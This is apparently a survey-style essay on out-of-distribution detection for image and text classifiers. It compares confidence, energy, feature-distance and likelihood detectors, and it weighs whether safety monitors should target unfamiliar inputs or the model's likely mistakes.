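The worst-case theorems do not rule out detectors that work on particular data, and researchers have built dozens of them. The common ones compute a quantity, such as the model's confidence, that engineers hope will differ on unfamiliar inputs. None of them estimates the probability that an input came from an out-of-distribution (OOD) source, which is harder to compute.

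An image classifier first turns the image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. It then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can use the numbers from any of these stages, or it can use a separate model of the images instead.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector takes the probability of the network's top answer, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flags the image if it is low:

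$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. MSP measures the network's confidence in its top class relative to its other classes, which do not include "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small gaps between logits, so with two classes, a gap of 5 gives an MSP of 99.3%.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier's confidence averaged 91%. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, MSP separated weblogs from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 0.61.

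Converting logits to probabilities discards information. Suppose a network gives logits of 8 for cat, 2 for truck and 1 for aeroplane on one image, and 4, −2 and −3 on another. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so the network gives 99.7% for cat both times. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

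$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The two images have energies of about −8 and −4, so a detector that flags energies above −6 would flag only the second. In a real pair, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

Energy measures how strongly an image activates the network's classes overall. Liu and colleagues relate it to how probable the image is, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this link. The training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the loss.

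In their tests on a network trained on CIFAR10, energy looked better. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted 51% of OOD images and energy accepted 33%. The share of OOD images accepted is the detector's pass rate (FPR95 in the literature), and lower is better. Average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919.

### Distance between features

A detector can also check whether an image's features resemble those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the features $h$ with the average features $\mu_c$ of each class:

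$$d(h) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary within a class. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Being 10 units from the average on the first adds 1 to the distance, while being 5 units from the average on the second adds 25. The score measures how unusual the network's features for an image are, so it depends on what information those features contain.

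Detectors that use a network's features can give opposite results to those that use its outputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes distorted images that a network labels confidently and correctly although people can't recognise them. MSP and energy, which use outputs, flagged none of these images. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses features, flagged all of them above a certain level of distortion, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary images.

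This doesn't make features the better choice in general. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared detectors on networks trained on four image collections:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.844 | 48.7% |
| Energy | 0.854 | 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.725 | 63.7% |
| Distance to the nearest training images' features | 0.862 | 43.2% |

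The energy score's early advantage over MSP has mostly disappeared. The Mahalanobis distance performed fairly well for networks trained on CIFAR10 (AUROC 0.879) but poorly for those trained on the full ImageNet dataset (0.667).

### Likelihood

The odds that an input $x$ is OOD depend on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the probability density of the training distribution and $p_{\text{out}}$ is that of OOD inputs. A generative model can estimate $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ directly, but it doesn't provide $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so a detector that flags inputs only because the model gives them a low density ignores half of the ratio.

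*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single measured quantity. Familiar readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD readings follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar source gives 2.5 and −2.5 the same density, so a detector that relies on that density must treat them alike. Yet at 2.5 the OOD density is about 20 times the familiar density, while at −2.5 the familiar density is about 1,100 times the OOD density.

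The perfect model has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving its mean far to the left makes it fit the familiar readings very badly, but density then falls as readings get larger, so the AUROC rises towards 0.921, the highest any detector could reach here.

The bad model scores higher only because the OOD readings happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the bad model would score 0.079 and the accurate model would still score 0.855. Someone who knew nothing about the OOD source would do better to keep the accurate model. The example still shows that a better model of familiar inputs isn't necessarily a better detector, and that the best detector depends on a source the training data don't describe.

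Density also depends on how engineers record the readings. If readings are uniform between 0 and 1, they all have the same density. If engineers record the squares instead, the density at the reading that was 0.1 is nine times the density at the reading that was 0.9, though the inputs haven't changed. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same input is the same either way.

Likelihoods can fail badly on images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.091 for the likelihoods of a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. The familiar set was CIFAR10 and the OOD set was house numbers. When one image from each set was compared, the house number had the higher likelihood in 91% of pairs. Li and colleagues attribute such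 results to generative models' tendency to fit local pixel patterns more than the objects in the picture.

Another explanation is that the most probable point can be very unusual. Take 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 image. The density is highest when they are all zero, but the length of the list, as a vector, is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. Detectors based on "typicality" would therefore flag the all-zero list. Li and colleagues object that this depends on choosing to check length. The average of the numbers is normally close to zero, so the all-zero list is typical by that measure. In the table from Barkley and colleagues, one typicality test reached 0.870 on house numbers but only 0.548 on CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes.

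Generative detectors work on some data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested one on recordings of brain activity. The detector was good at finding recordings that the researchers had altered, but gave little information about which unaltered recordings the classifier would get wrong. MSP predicted those errors well, except at its very highest values.

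### What a classifier never needed to learn

Li and colleagues mainly criticize using a classifier's outputs or features to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that a model trained only to tell familiar classes apart need not learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

A network trained on three CIFAR10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reached 95% accuracy. The features it computed for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Dogs are likely to share whatever distinguishes a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, such as fur. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

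A network can also have low confidence on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is defensible and the network is rightly unsure. When Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects from outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that MSP tends to confuse hard familiar images with OOD ones, and that some other detectors do so less.

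Li and colleagues measured how common these failures are in 14 ImageNet models, using three OOD collections (ImageNet-OOD, close-up textures and nature photographs). MSP's pass rate averaged 66.5%, and energy and two similar scores also averaged over 60%. The rates varied widely, with MSP passing 83% of ImageNet-OOD on a small network and 45% of the nature photographs on the largest one. On images of striped surfaces, all the output-based scores were close to chance.

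They got similar results with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors using output-based scores passed at least 95% of the sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of those from a question-answering collection. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have judged many of them correctly.

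### Testing with an oracle

A detector may perform poorly because it uses good features badly or because the features lack the information needed to separate familiar images from OOD ones. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues trained a linear "oracle" classifier on labelled features from both groups, which no real detector has, and tested it on new images from the same groups. The oracle still couldn't separate the harder collections cleanly, and they treat the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score as error that no feature-based detector could remove. That claim is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find.

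In a second test, they used the OOD images to choose which combinations of features to include in the Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs, so nobody could have picked a good set in advance from familiar images alone.

Later work has found both problems elsewhere, in different proportions. *MOOD* (2026) ran a flexible oracle on networks that predict the properties of materials. The oracle's AUROC averaged 0.542 across 264 settings, so in most of them the features seem to have held almost no usable information about an input's origin. In some settings, though, the AUROC came close to 1.0.

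Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found nearly the reverse. He or she measured how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. A linear oracle could use these responses to distinguish familiar from OOD inputs, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 settings, but no detector fitted only to familiar data could match it.

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The test treated office memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A check for the same fault in 24 standard pairs of data sets flagged one, which is hard for other reasons, so faults of this kind probably don't explain the wider pattern of failures.

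### Disagreement between models

Many researchers have hoped to separate two reasons for being unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, as with a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle the model's parameters. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and see how far they disagree. If $p_\theta$ is the prediction of a network with parameters $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over plausible parameters and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then

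$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

Suppose two networks both give an image 50% for cat and 50% for truck. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives 100% for cat and the other 100% for truck, their average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty seems to be what OOD detection requires, because networks that make similar predictions on familiar images might make different ones on strange images.

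Li and colleagues point out that this signal fades as more training data of the familiar kind narrow the range of plausible parameters. Eventually all the plausible networks are nearly the same and give nearly the same outputs for every input, including both dogs and house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero, even though OOD inputs are as common as before. In their experiment, a final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at OOD detection as its training set grew, until it was about as bad as a single network with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

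The experiment favors Li and colleagues' argument because data can determine the parameters of one linear layer. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed with each other, which suggests that many parameters of a whole network may stay undetermined. Copies of their larger model, which had much more training data, disagreed less often, as Li and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect. Disagreement may therefore be useful for a long time, but engineers should not expect more of the same data to make it more useful.

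*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that samples slightly different parameters and measures how much the predictions change. Its basic version was competitive with the best standard detectors but didn't beat them, though a second version outperformed them on very dissimilar images.

### Training on outliers

If the classifier never learned what separates familiar inputs from others, engineers could try to teach it. In outlier exposure, they collect a set of OOD images and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it meets one. The loss is

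$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(x, y)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(x', u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, $y$ the correct label, $u$ the even spread (10% each for ten classes) and $w$ the weight on the outliers.

This can greatly improve detection. Liu and colleagues trained a network to give high energy to outliers, which they took from a large collection of small web images. On CIFAR10, the average pass rate fell from 33% to 3.3%, while ordinary outlier exposure reached 8.5%.

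Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR10 networks, one with outlier exposure. That network was better at detecting most new-class inputs, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers it had trained on. But it lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy under covariate shift, when the test images showed the familiar classes with added noise or blur, or came from other collections. A network that has learned to be unsure about a broad range of unusual images will also be unsure about unusual images of familiar classes. This tradeoff is bad for a driving system, since the car will probably meet fog far more often than a new kind of object. The result comes from one small architecture and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems.

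Adding an extra class for "other" removes the need to fake uncertainty, but the network still needs examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for text, also acknowledges that it is hard to find outliers that fully represent those encountered in use.

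### Larger models and easier cases

Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for networks that have learned only to separate a few classes. Many recent systems start from a general-purpose network trained on vast numbers of unlabelled images, which may have learned to tell dogs from cats even if the final task doesn't require it. Barkley and colleagues applied a plain Mahalanobis distance, without class labels, to the features of one such network, DINOv3. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the largest version they tried had an AUROC of 0.983 on house numbers, 1.000 on celebrity faces and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. On two harder tests with 200 ImageNet classes, it scored 0.865 and 0.908. Features from a 4-billion-parameter language model gave an AUROC of 0.903 for requests that a chatbot had not been set up to handle.

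Scale has not closed the gap completely. With the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and real detectors did noticeably worse.

A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better basis for a detector. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training method. Average detection performance improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level reached by the original training method, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. No detector was best for every version.

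How well detection works depends mostly on how different the OOD inputs are. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier and reported the best result for each collection:

| OOD images | Lowest pass rate among 21 detectors |
| --- | --- |
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
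| Textures | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The first four figures are much better than the averages in Li and colleagues' study, but they somewhat overstate the detectors' performance because choosing the best detector for each collection requires labelled OOD images. The classifier had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which is the source of ImageNet-OOD's pictures, and Li and colleagues had already noticed that detection was much better for models trained this way.

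Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's test set that turned out to show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that someone had labelled as an electric ray. The pictures came through the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on differences in how people took or selected the photographs. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label.

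Some detectors from 2026 try to escape the critique by measuring something new. Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, uses curvature, which is roughly how quickly the slope of the energy changes as the features change. For a network whose last step is linear, the curvature equals

$$\sum_i p_i\, \lVert w_i - \bar{w} \rVert^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $w_i$ the list of weights that produces its logit, and $\bar{w}$ the average of those lists weighted by probability. If one class has nearly all the probability, the sum is close to zero. Curvature is therefore another measure of uncertainty about the label, and a dog that the network confidently calls a truck would still pass. FOLD rescales the features first, which changes the probabilities but not this dependence. Its best version improved the average AUROC to 0.879 and the pass rate to 40.1%.

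Jaziri and colleagues accept much of the critique and do not use a classifier. Their detector, DISC, uses a diffusion model to remove noise from an input and records several measures of similarity to the original at different stages. It matches or beats existing detectors on images and tabular data, and can also sort OOD inputs by type, which detectors that use a single score do badly. Its designers still have to choose the measures, and that choice determines which kinds of difference DISC can detect.

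Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried models that match images with text. These can compare a picture with the names of familiar classes and with a list of other things it might show. The best pass rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 51% when the list contained about 20,000 names of related objects generated by a language model, and 6% when it contained the 522 correct names instead. The models could already distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray, but only if the list included the barb.

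## Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for likely mistakes?

Li and colleagues criticised out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for being bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues object that even a perfect detector would not be enough. To make a system safe, an engineer needs to know which of the model's answers are wrong, and an input's unfamiliarity is only a clue to that.

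Researchers have studied both targets since at least 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel presented detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as related problems. They tested maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a model assigns to its top answer, on both. Later work mostly treated the problems separately, with different methods and tests.

### Unfamiliarity as a proxy

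OOD detection rejects unfamiliar inputs to catch wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues trace it to the mistaken belief that what a network knows is the same as what its training data contain. A network can be right about an unfamiliar input, like the overexposed cat, and wrong about a familiar one, like the frog it labelled as a ship. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs therefore makes the system less available by rejecting some correct answers, and less safe by accepting some wrong ones.

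The recommendation is more about how to judge monitors than how to build them. An OOD detector and a failure predictor can be the same software, with the same training data and the same score, and differ only in which test cases count as bad. The test images already have labels, so researchers can easily find the model's mistakes by running it, and they don't need to use unfamiliarity as a proxy.

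Averly and Chao proposed a similar criterion in 2023. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), it uses the model's own results to decide what counts as out-of-distribution, both for new classes and for covariate shift, while some other researchers treat every covariate-shifted image as out-of-distribution.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a model receives 9,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It gets 2% of the familiar inputs wrong and 30% of the unfamiliar ones.

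| | Inputs | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 480 | 9,520 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs. It catches 300 of the 480 errors, or 62.5%, but also rejects 700 correct answers, so 70% of its alarms are false. Its alarms have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs but only 0.78 for detecting errors.

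The detector still helps considerably. It cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 4.8% to 2%, while rejecting 1,000 inputs at random would catch only about 48 errors. But 180 errors remain, and better OOD detection can't remove them. A failure predictor that also rejected 1,000 inputs would do better if it caught at least 301 errors, whether on familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

The result depends heavily on what the unfamiliar inputs are. If all 1,000 belonged to new classes, the model would get every one of them wrong, and the perfect detector would catch 1,000 of 1,180 errors (85%) with no false alarms.

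### The experiments

Guérin and colleagues ran this comparison on real networks. They used three collections of small images as the familiar inputs: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and a set of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets, of which three contained new classes, three had covariate shift (brightness, blur or pixelation) and three were adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 pairings on two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

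They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image. Even in the 18 new-class scenarios, which should suit it best, the detector's median recall (the share of the model's errors that it caught) was below 0.93. Recall was lower under covariate shift and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

The 0.93 figure probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because it depends on how many new-class images the test contains. If a network has 93% accuracy on familiar images, roughly what both architectures reach on CIFAR10, and the test has equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, the network makes 7 errors on familiar images for every 100 on new-class ones. The perfect detector catches 100 of those 107 errors, or about 93%. If only one image in a hundred belonged to a new class, it would catch about 13% of the errors.

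The second experiment compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, and two versions of ReAct. ReAct clips unusually large values inside the network before computing MSP or energy. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. The rankings depended on whether the monitors were meant to detect wrong predictions or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for wrong predictions, but not for OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for wrong predictions. An engineer who wants to catch errors could therefore choose the wrong monitor by relying on published OOD scores.

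The researchers used small images and older networks. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box needs an alarm threshold, and the researchers gave each of those monitors the threshold that worked best on the test, which nobody would know in advance.

### Leaving mistakes out of the monitor's training data

Engineers usually fit a monitor to all of the model's training data. This is slightly wrong if the monitor is meant to catch mistakes, because the model misclassifies some of those examples. One of the networks in the study got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. An OOD detector ought to accept images like these, but a failure predictor ought to reject them.

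A few misclassified images can affect Outside-the-Box, because the most extreme examples set the edges of each box and a single stray image can stretch it. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of alarms that were correct stayed at 0.68 after rounding, though a statistical test detected a slight decline. The gain is small but takes almost no extra work to get, and they tried this on only one monitor.

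### What later studies found

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made much the same argument at about the same time in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, with a wider range of tests. They complained that papers on OOD detection typically give catching a classifier's failures as their goal, then test something else. They prefer to measure the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. This measure also accounts for the model's own accuracy, so making the model worse in ways that are easy to detect doesn't improve a monitor's score.

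The following results are for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, trained first on a large image collection and then on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen subtypes of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
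| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance is ahead only on some new classes. Across all their data sets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat the MSP baseline over a realistic range of failures. OOD methods did best on new classes very unlike the familiar ones.

They also found that many comparisons may have underrated MSP. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a very confident network produces many scores that round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding alone reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.949 to 0.859.

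Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) explain in *ImageNet-OOD* how a detector can improve on one target, unfamiliar inputs or likely mistakes, while getting worse on the other. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks, using both targets. One of them, Max-Logit, uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability.

| Bad cases | MSP | Max-Logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New-class images | AUROC 0.798 | AUROC 0.805 |
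| New-class images and misclassified familiar images | AUROC 0.869 | AUROC 0.841 |

The reversal looks odd because new-class images count as bad in both rows. When Yang and colleagues separated the images by type, they found the two scores ranked new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit's advantage came from ranking misclassified familiar images as more trustworthy. This improves results on the usual OOD test, because those images come from the familiar source, but it is a defect in a safety monitor.

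They also give an example of how a false alarm could arise. A network identified a photograph of an ostrich correctly with almost 100% confidence, and it was still correct, with 98% confidence, after they zoomed in on the bird. A detector called ViM scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

More recent work supports the distinction but makes it harder to choose one approach. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. Simple scores based on the model's probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes in both families of network tested. As the images became less like the training data, other scores did best, and which ones depended on the network. A monitor that has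 to catch every kind of failure may therefore need more than one score.

### Are labelled failures too scarce?

One of several good arguments for OOD detection is that a well-trained model makes few mistakes, so engineers have few examples for training a monitor to predict them. If a model errs once in 10,000 inputs, engineers would have to label 1.8 million inputs to collect 180 errors, the number on familiar inputs in the example above. But they can fit an OOD detector to the model's plentiful training data without any examples of errors.

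However, a monitor can be designed to detect errors without being trained on any. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, none of which was fitted to examples of failure. Engineers can also create errors for a monitor to learn from. Han and Zhang trained a second network, a "mentor", to predict when an image classifier would be wrong, and found that training it on errors caused by slight adversarial changes to the images helped more than training it on ordinary errors.

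The scarcity of known failures is a more serious problem for testing, because nobody can accurately measure from so few what share of failures a monitor catches. But this applies equally to an OOD detector if the aim is to know whether it makes the system safer.

### Does a record of past failures prepare a monitor for new ones?

The failures engineers fear most are often ones nobody thought of, so no collection of known mistakes includes them. A monitor trained on mistakes caused by motion blur and fog might not react to a fallen power line. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is at least designed to flag anything new.

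Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from researchers who want monitors to target errors. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), whose team includes Guérin, studied how to choose the alarm threshold. They tested 24 combinations of data, network and monitor against nine threats, made up of new classes, covariate shifts and attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on examples of the same threat used in the test. Without such examples, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better than tuning on examples of the other eight threats. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which often assumed the threat was known, may have overstated how well monitors would perform in practice.

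This problem also affects OOD detectors, and three of the four monitors in the study are standard OOD detectors. They also miss some inputs that nobody anticipated. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions from photographs without pen marks, then tested 40 detection methods on photographs with pen marks. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the other methods also did worse when the colour of an unfamiliar object differed from that of the region the network had learned to examine. This is roughly the opposite of what one would want from a safeguard against unexpected inputs.

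Tests that judge monitors by errors can still include unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images and complain that papers on error detection rarely do so.

### New classes guarantee an error

A classifier whose only classes are cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly. For most applications, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines an input as out-of-distribution if its correct label is not one of the model's classes, and says the model should make no prediction for it. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) applies the same idea to self-driving cars. The model should still recognise a car in snow, and a detector should reject a deer if the model has no deer class.

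The two sides mostly agree about new-class inputs. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect OOD detector never raises a false alarm over such an input, and their criterion already counts these inputs as errors. *TrustLoRA* (2025) likewise groups new-class inputs with misclassified inputs from familiar classes, as failures the system should reject. But dividing the work as the driving example suggests leaves a gap, because the model may fail to recognise the car in the snow. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that a system also needs a detector for covariate shift when its performance is likely to drop, for example at night.

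The guarantee also covers only the label, not the outcome. For example, a car that mislabels a deer as a dog may still brake.

Some scores are better at finding new classes and others at finding ordinary mistakes, so engineers could use one of each. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if it passes both a threshold on an OOD score and a threshold on MSP. They tested this on ImageNet photographs mixed with images of new classes. When the new classes were very unlike the familiar ones, using the Mahalanobis distance alongside MSP reduced the average error rate among accepted answers from 9.8% to 7.7%. When the new classes resembled familiar ones, the rate fell from 24.1% to 22.6%.

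These figures are optimistic because the scoring method picks the best pair of thresholds using the test answers, so adding a second threshold can never make the result worse. In one check, Li, Sha and colleagues set the thresholds beforehand using one kind of new-class image and tested them on another. Using both scores gave 26.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, against 24.9 for the better single score.

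A separate OOD alarm can also help engineers decide what to do next. Jaziri and colleagues point out that different kinds of shift have different risks and remedies. Software might clean up a noisy camera image, while a new class calls for new training data. An alarm that indicates only a likely mistake doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Should a certifier credit a lucky answer?

Guérin and colleagues count the rejection of a correct answer as a false alarm, even if nobody had tested the model in those conditions. A safety assessor might reasonably disagree. A pilot who exceeds the maximum speed once and lands safely has not extended the flight envelope. Similarly, one correct answer in a new condition doesn't show that a model is competent there, since a model that is wrong 95% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting that input right. On this view, the 700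 correct answers that the perfect detector rejected in the 10,000-input example were never approved for use, so rejecting them was not a mistake. Anthony and colleagues note that recent regulatory guidance in the US and EU has stressed the need to handle OOD inputs.

This seems to me a strong argument where no test results exist.

The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs is weaker where engineers have labelled results for them. At brightness factor 2, the CIFAR10 network labelled about 800 of every 1,000 images correctly, too many to attribute to luck. Once engineers have such results, the condition has been tested, and the assessor can decide whether the error rate is acceptable. Familiarity doesn't rule out luck either, since networks with equal scores on ordinary images can behave very differently elsewhere.

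### Does an OOD detector outlast the model?

Retraining a model changes which inputs it gets wrong, so a failure predictor may need rebuilding each time. But a description of the training data stays valid as long as the data do. Monitoring based on that description could save considerable work for a manufacturer that updates its software monthly and has to get each monitor approved.

The saving applies only to detectors that examine the input independently of the model, such as those based on a separate generative model. Most common detectors use the model's own outputs or features, so engineers have to refit them, or at least reset their thresholds, after every update. They may even have to switch detectors, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best choice varied with the geometry of the network's features. By measuring that geometry, they could shortlist good detectors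 for a new network without any OOD data, but this worked well only between closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

Failure predictors are not always specific to one model. Han and Zhang report that a mentor trained on one classifier's errors could also predict another's. That is plausible where both models tend to misclassify the same images, but a monitor that relies on this overlap will miss errors that only the new model makes.

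### When nobody knows what the model has seen

All these arguments assume that engineers know what the training data contain. For many current models they don't, because the data are too vast to inspect or the developer has not disclosed them. Anthony and colleagues therefore left out large pretrained models such as CLIP, which links images with text. The training data for such models probably included the public test images, or similar pen marks and colour charts, so the researchers could not have been confident that these inputs were unfamiliar.

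An error is easier to define than an unfamiliar input. Someone who knows the right answer to a question can check a model's answer without knowing anything about its training. Han and Zhang stress that their mentor needs no knowledge of the classifier's training data, although creating the adversarial images that worked best for training the mentor requires access to the classifier's parameters. Undisclosed training data are still a problem, because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test, and its error rate will then be lower on that test than in use.

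Companies that deploy such models can also define "familiar" by intended use instead of training data. A bank could collect requests that its customer-service chatbot is meant to handle and flag any new request that looks different from them. This is useful, but it is closer to enforcing an operational design domain than to detecting departures from the training distribution. A request for a poem, for example, would be outside the bank's domain even though the model could easily write one.

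### What the two sides disagree about

If both sides want safety, they can agree on when to reject an input. Let a miss cost $c$ times as much as a false alarm, and let $p$ be the probability that the model is wrong. Accepting the input costs $cp$ on average and rejecting it costs $1-p$, so the monitor should reject it when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should reject any input with more than about a 4.8% chance of error. In the 10,000-input example, a monitor that detects only whether an input is familiar should therefore accept the familiar inputs, which have a 2% error rate, and reject the others, which have a 30% error rate.

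The two sides disagree about what value of $p$ to use under untested conditions. Supporters of OOD detection would assume a high value. Their opponents would estimate it from the model's confidence or its record under other shifts, but those estimates may not hold under the new conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 such inputs and the true error rate could be either 3% or 30%. The table gives the extra loss from the wrong decision, in units of one false alarm.

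| Cost of a miss | Rejecting all when the error rate is 3% | Accepting all when the error rate is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 false alarms | 370 | 5,300 |
| 3 false alarms | 880 | 200 |

Assuming the worst is by far the less harmful mistake when misses are very harmful, but the more harmful one when a miss is only a few times as bad as a false alarm. A medical system that can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist is probably in the first situation. A car is harder to place, because a false alarm that makes it brake on a motorway, or hand control to a driver who isn't ready, can itself cause a crash.

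## How well can a learned system's mistakes be predicted?

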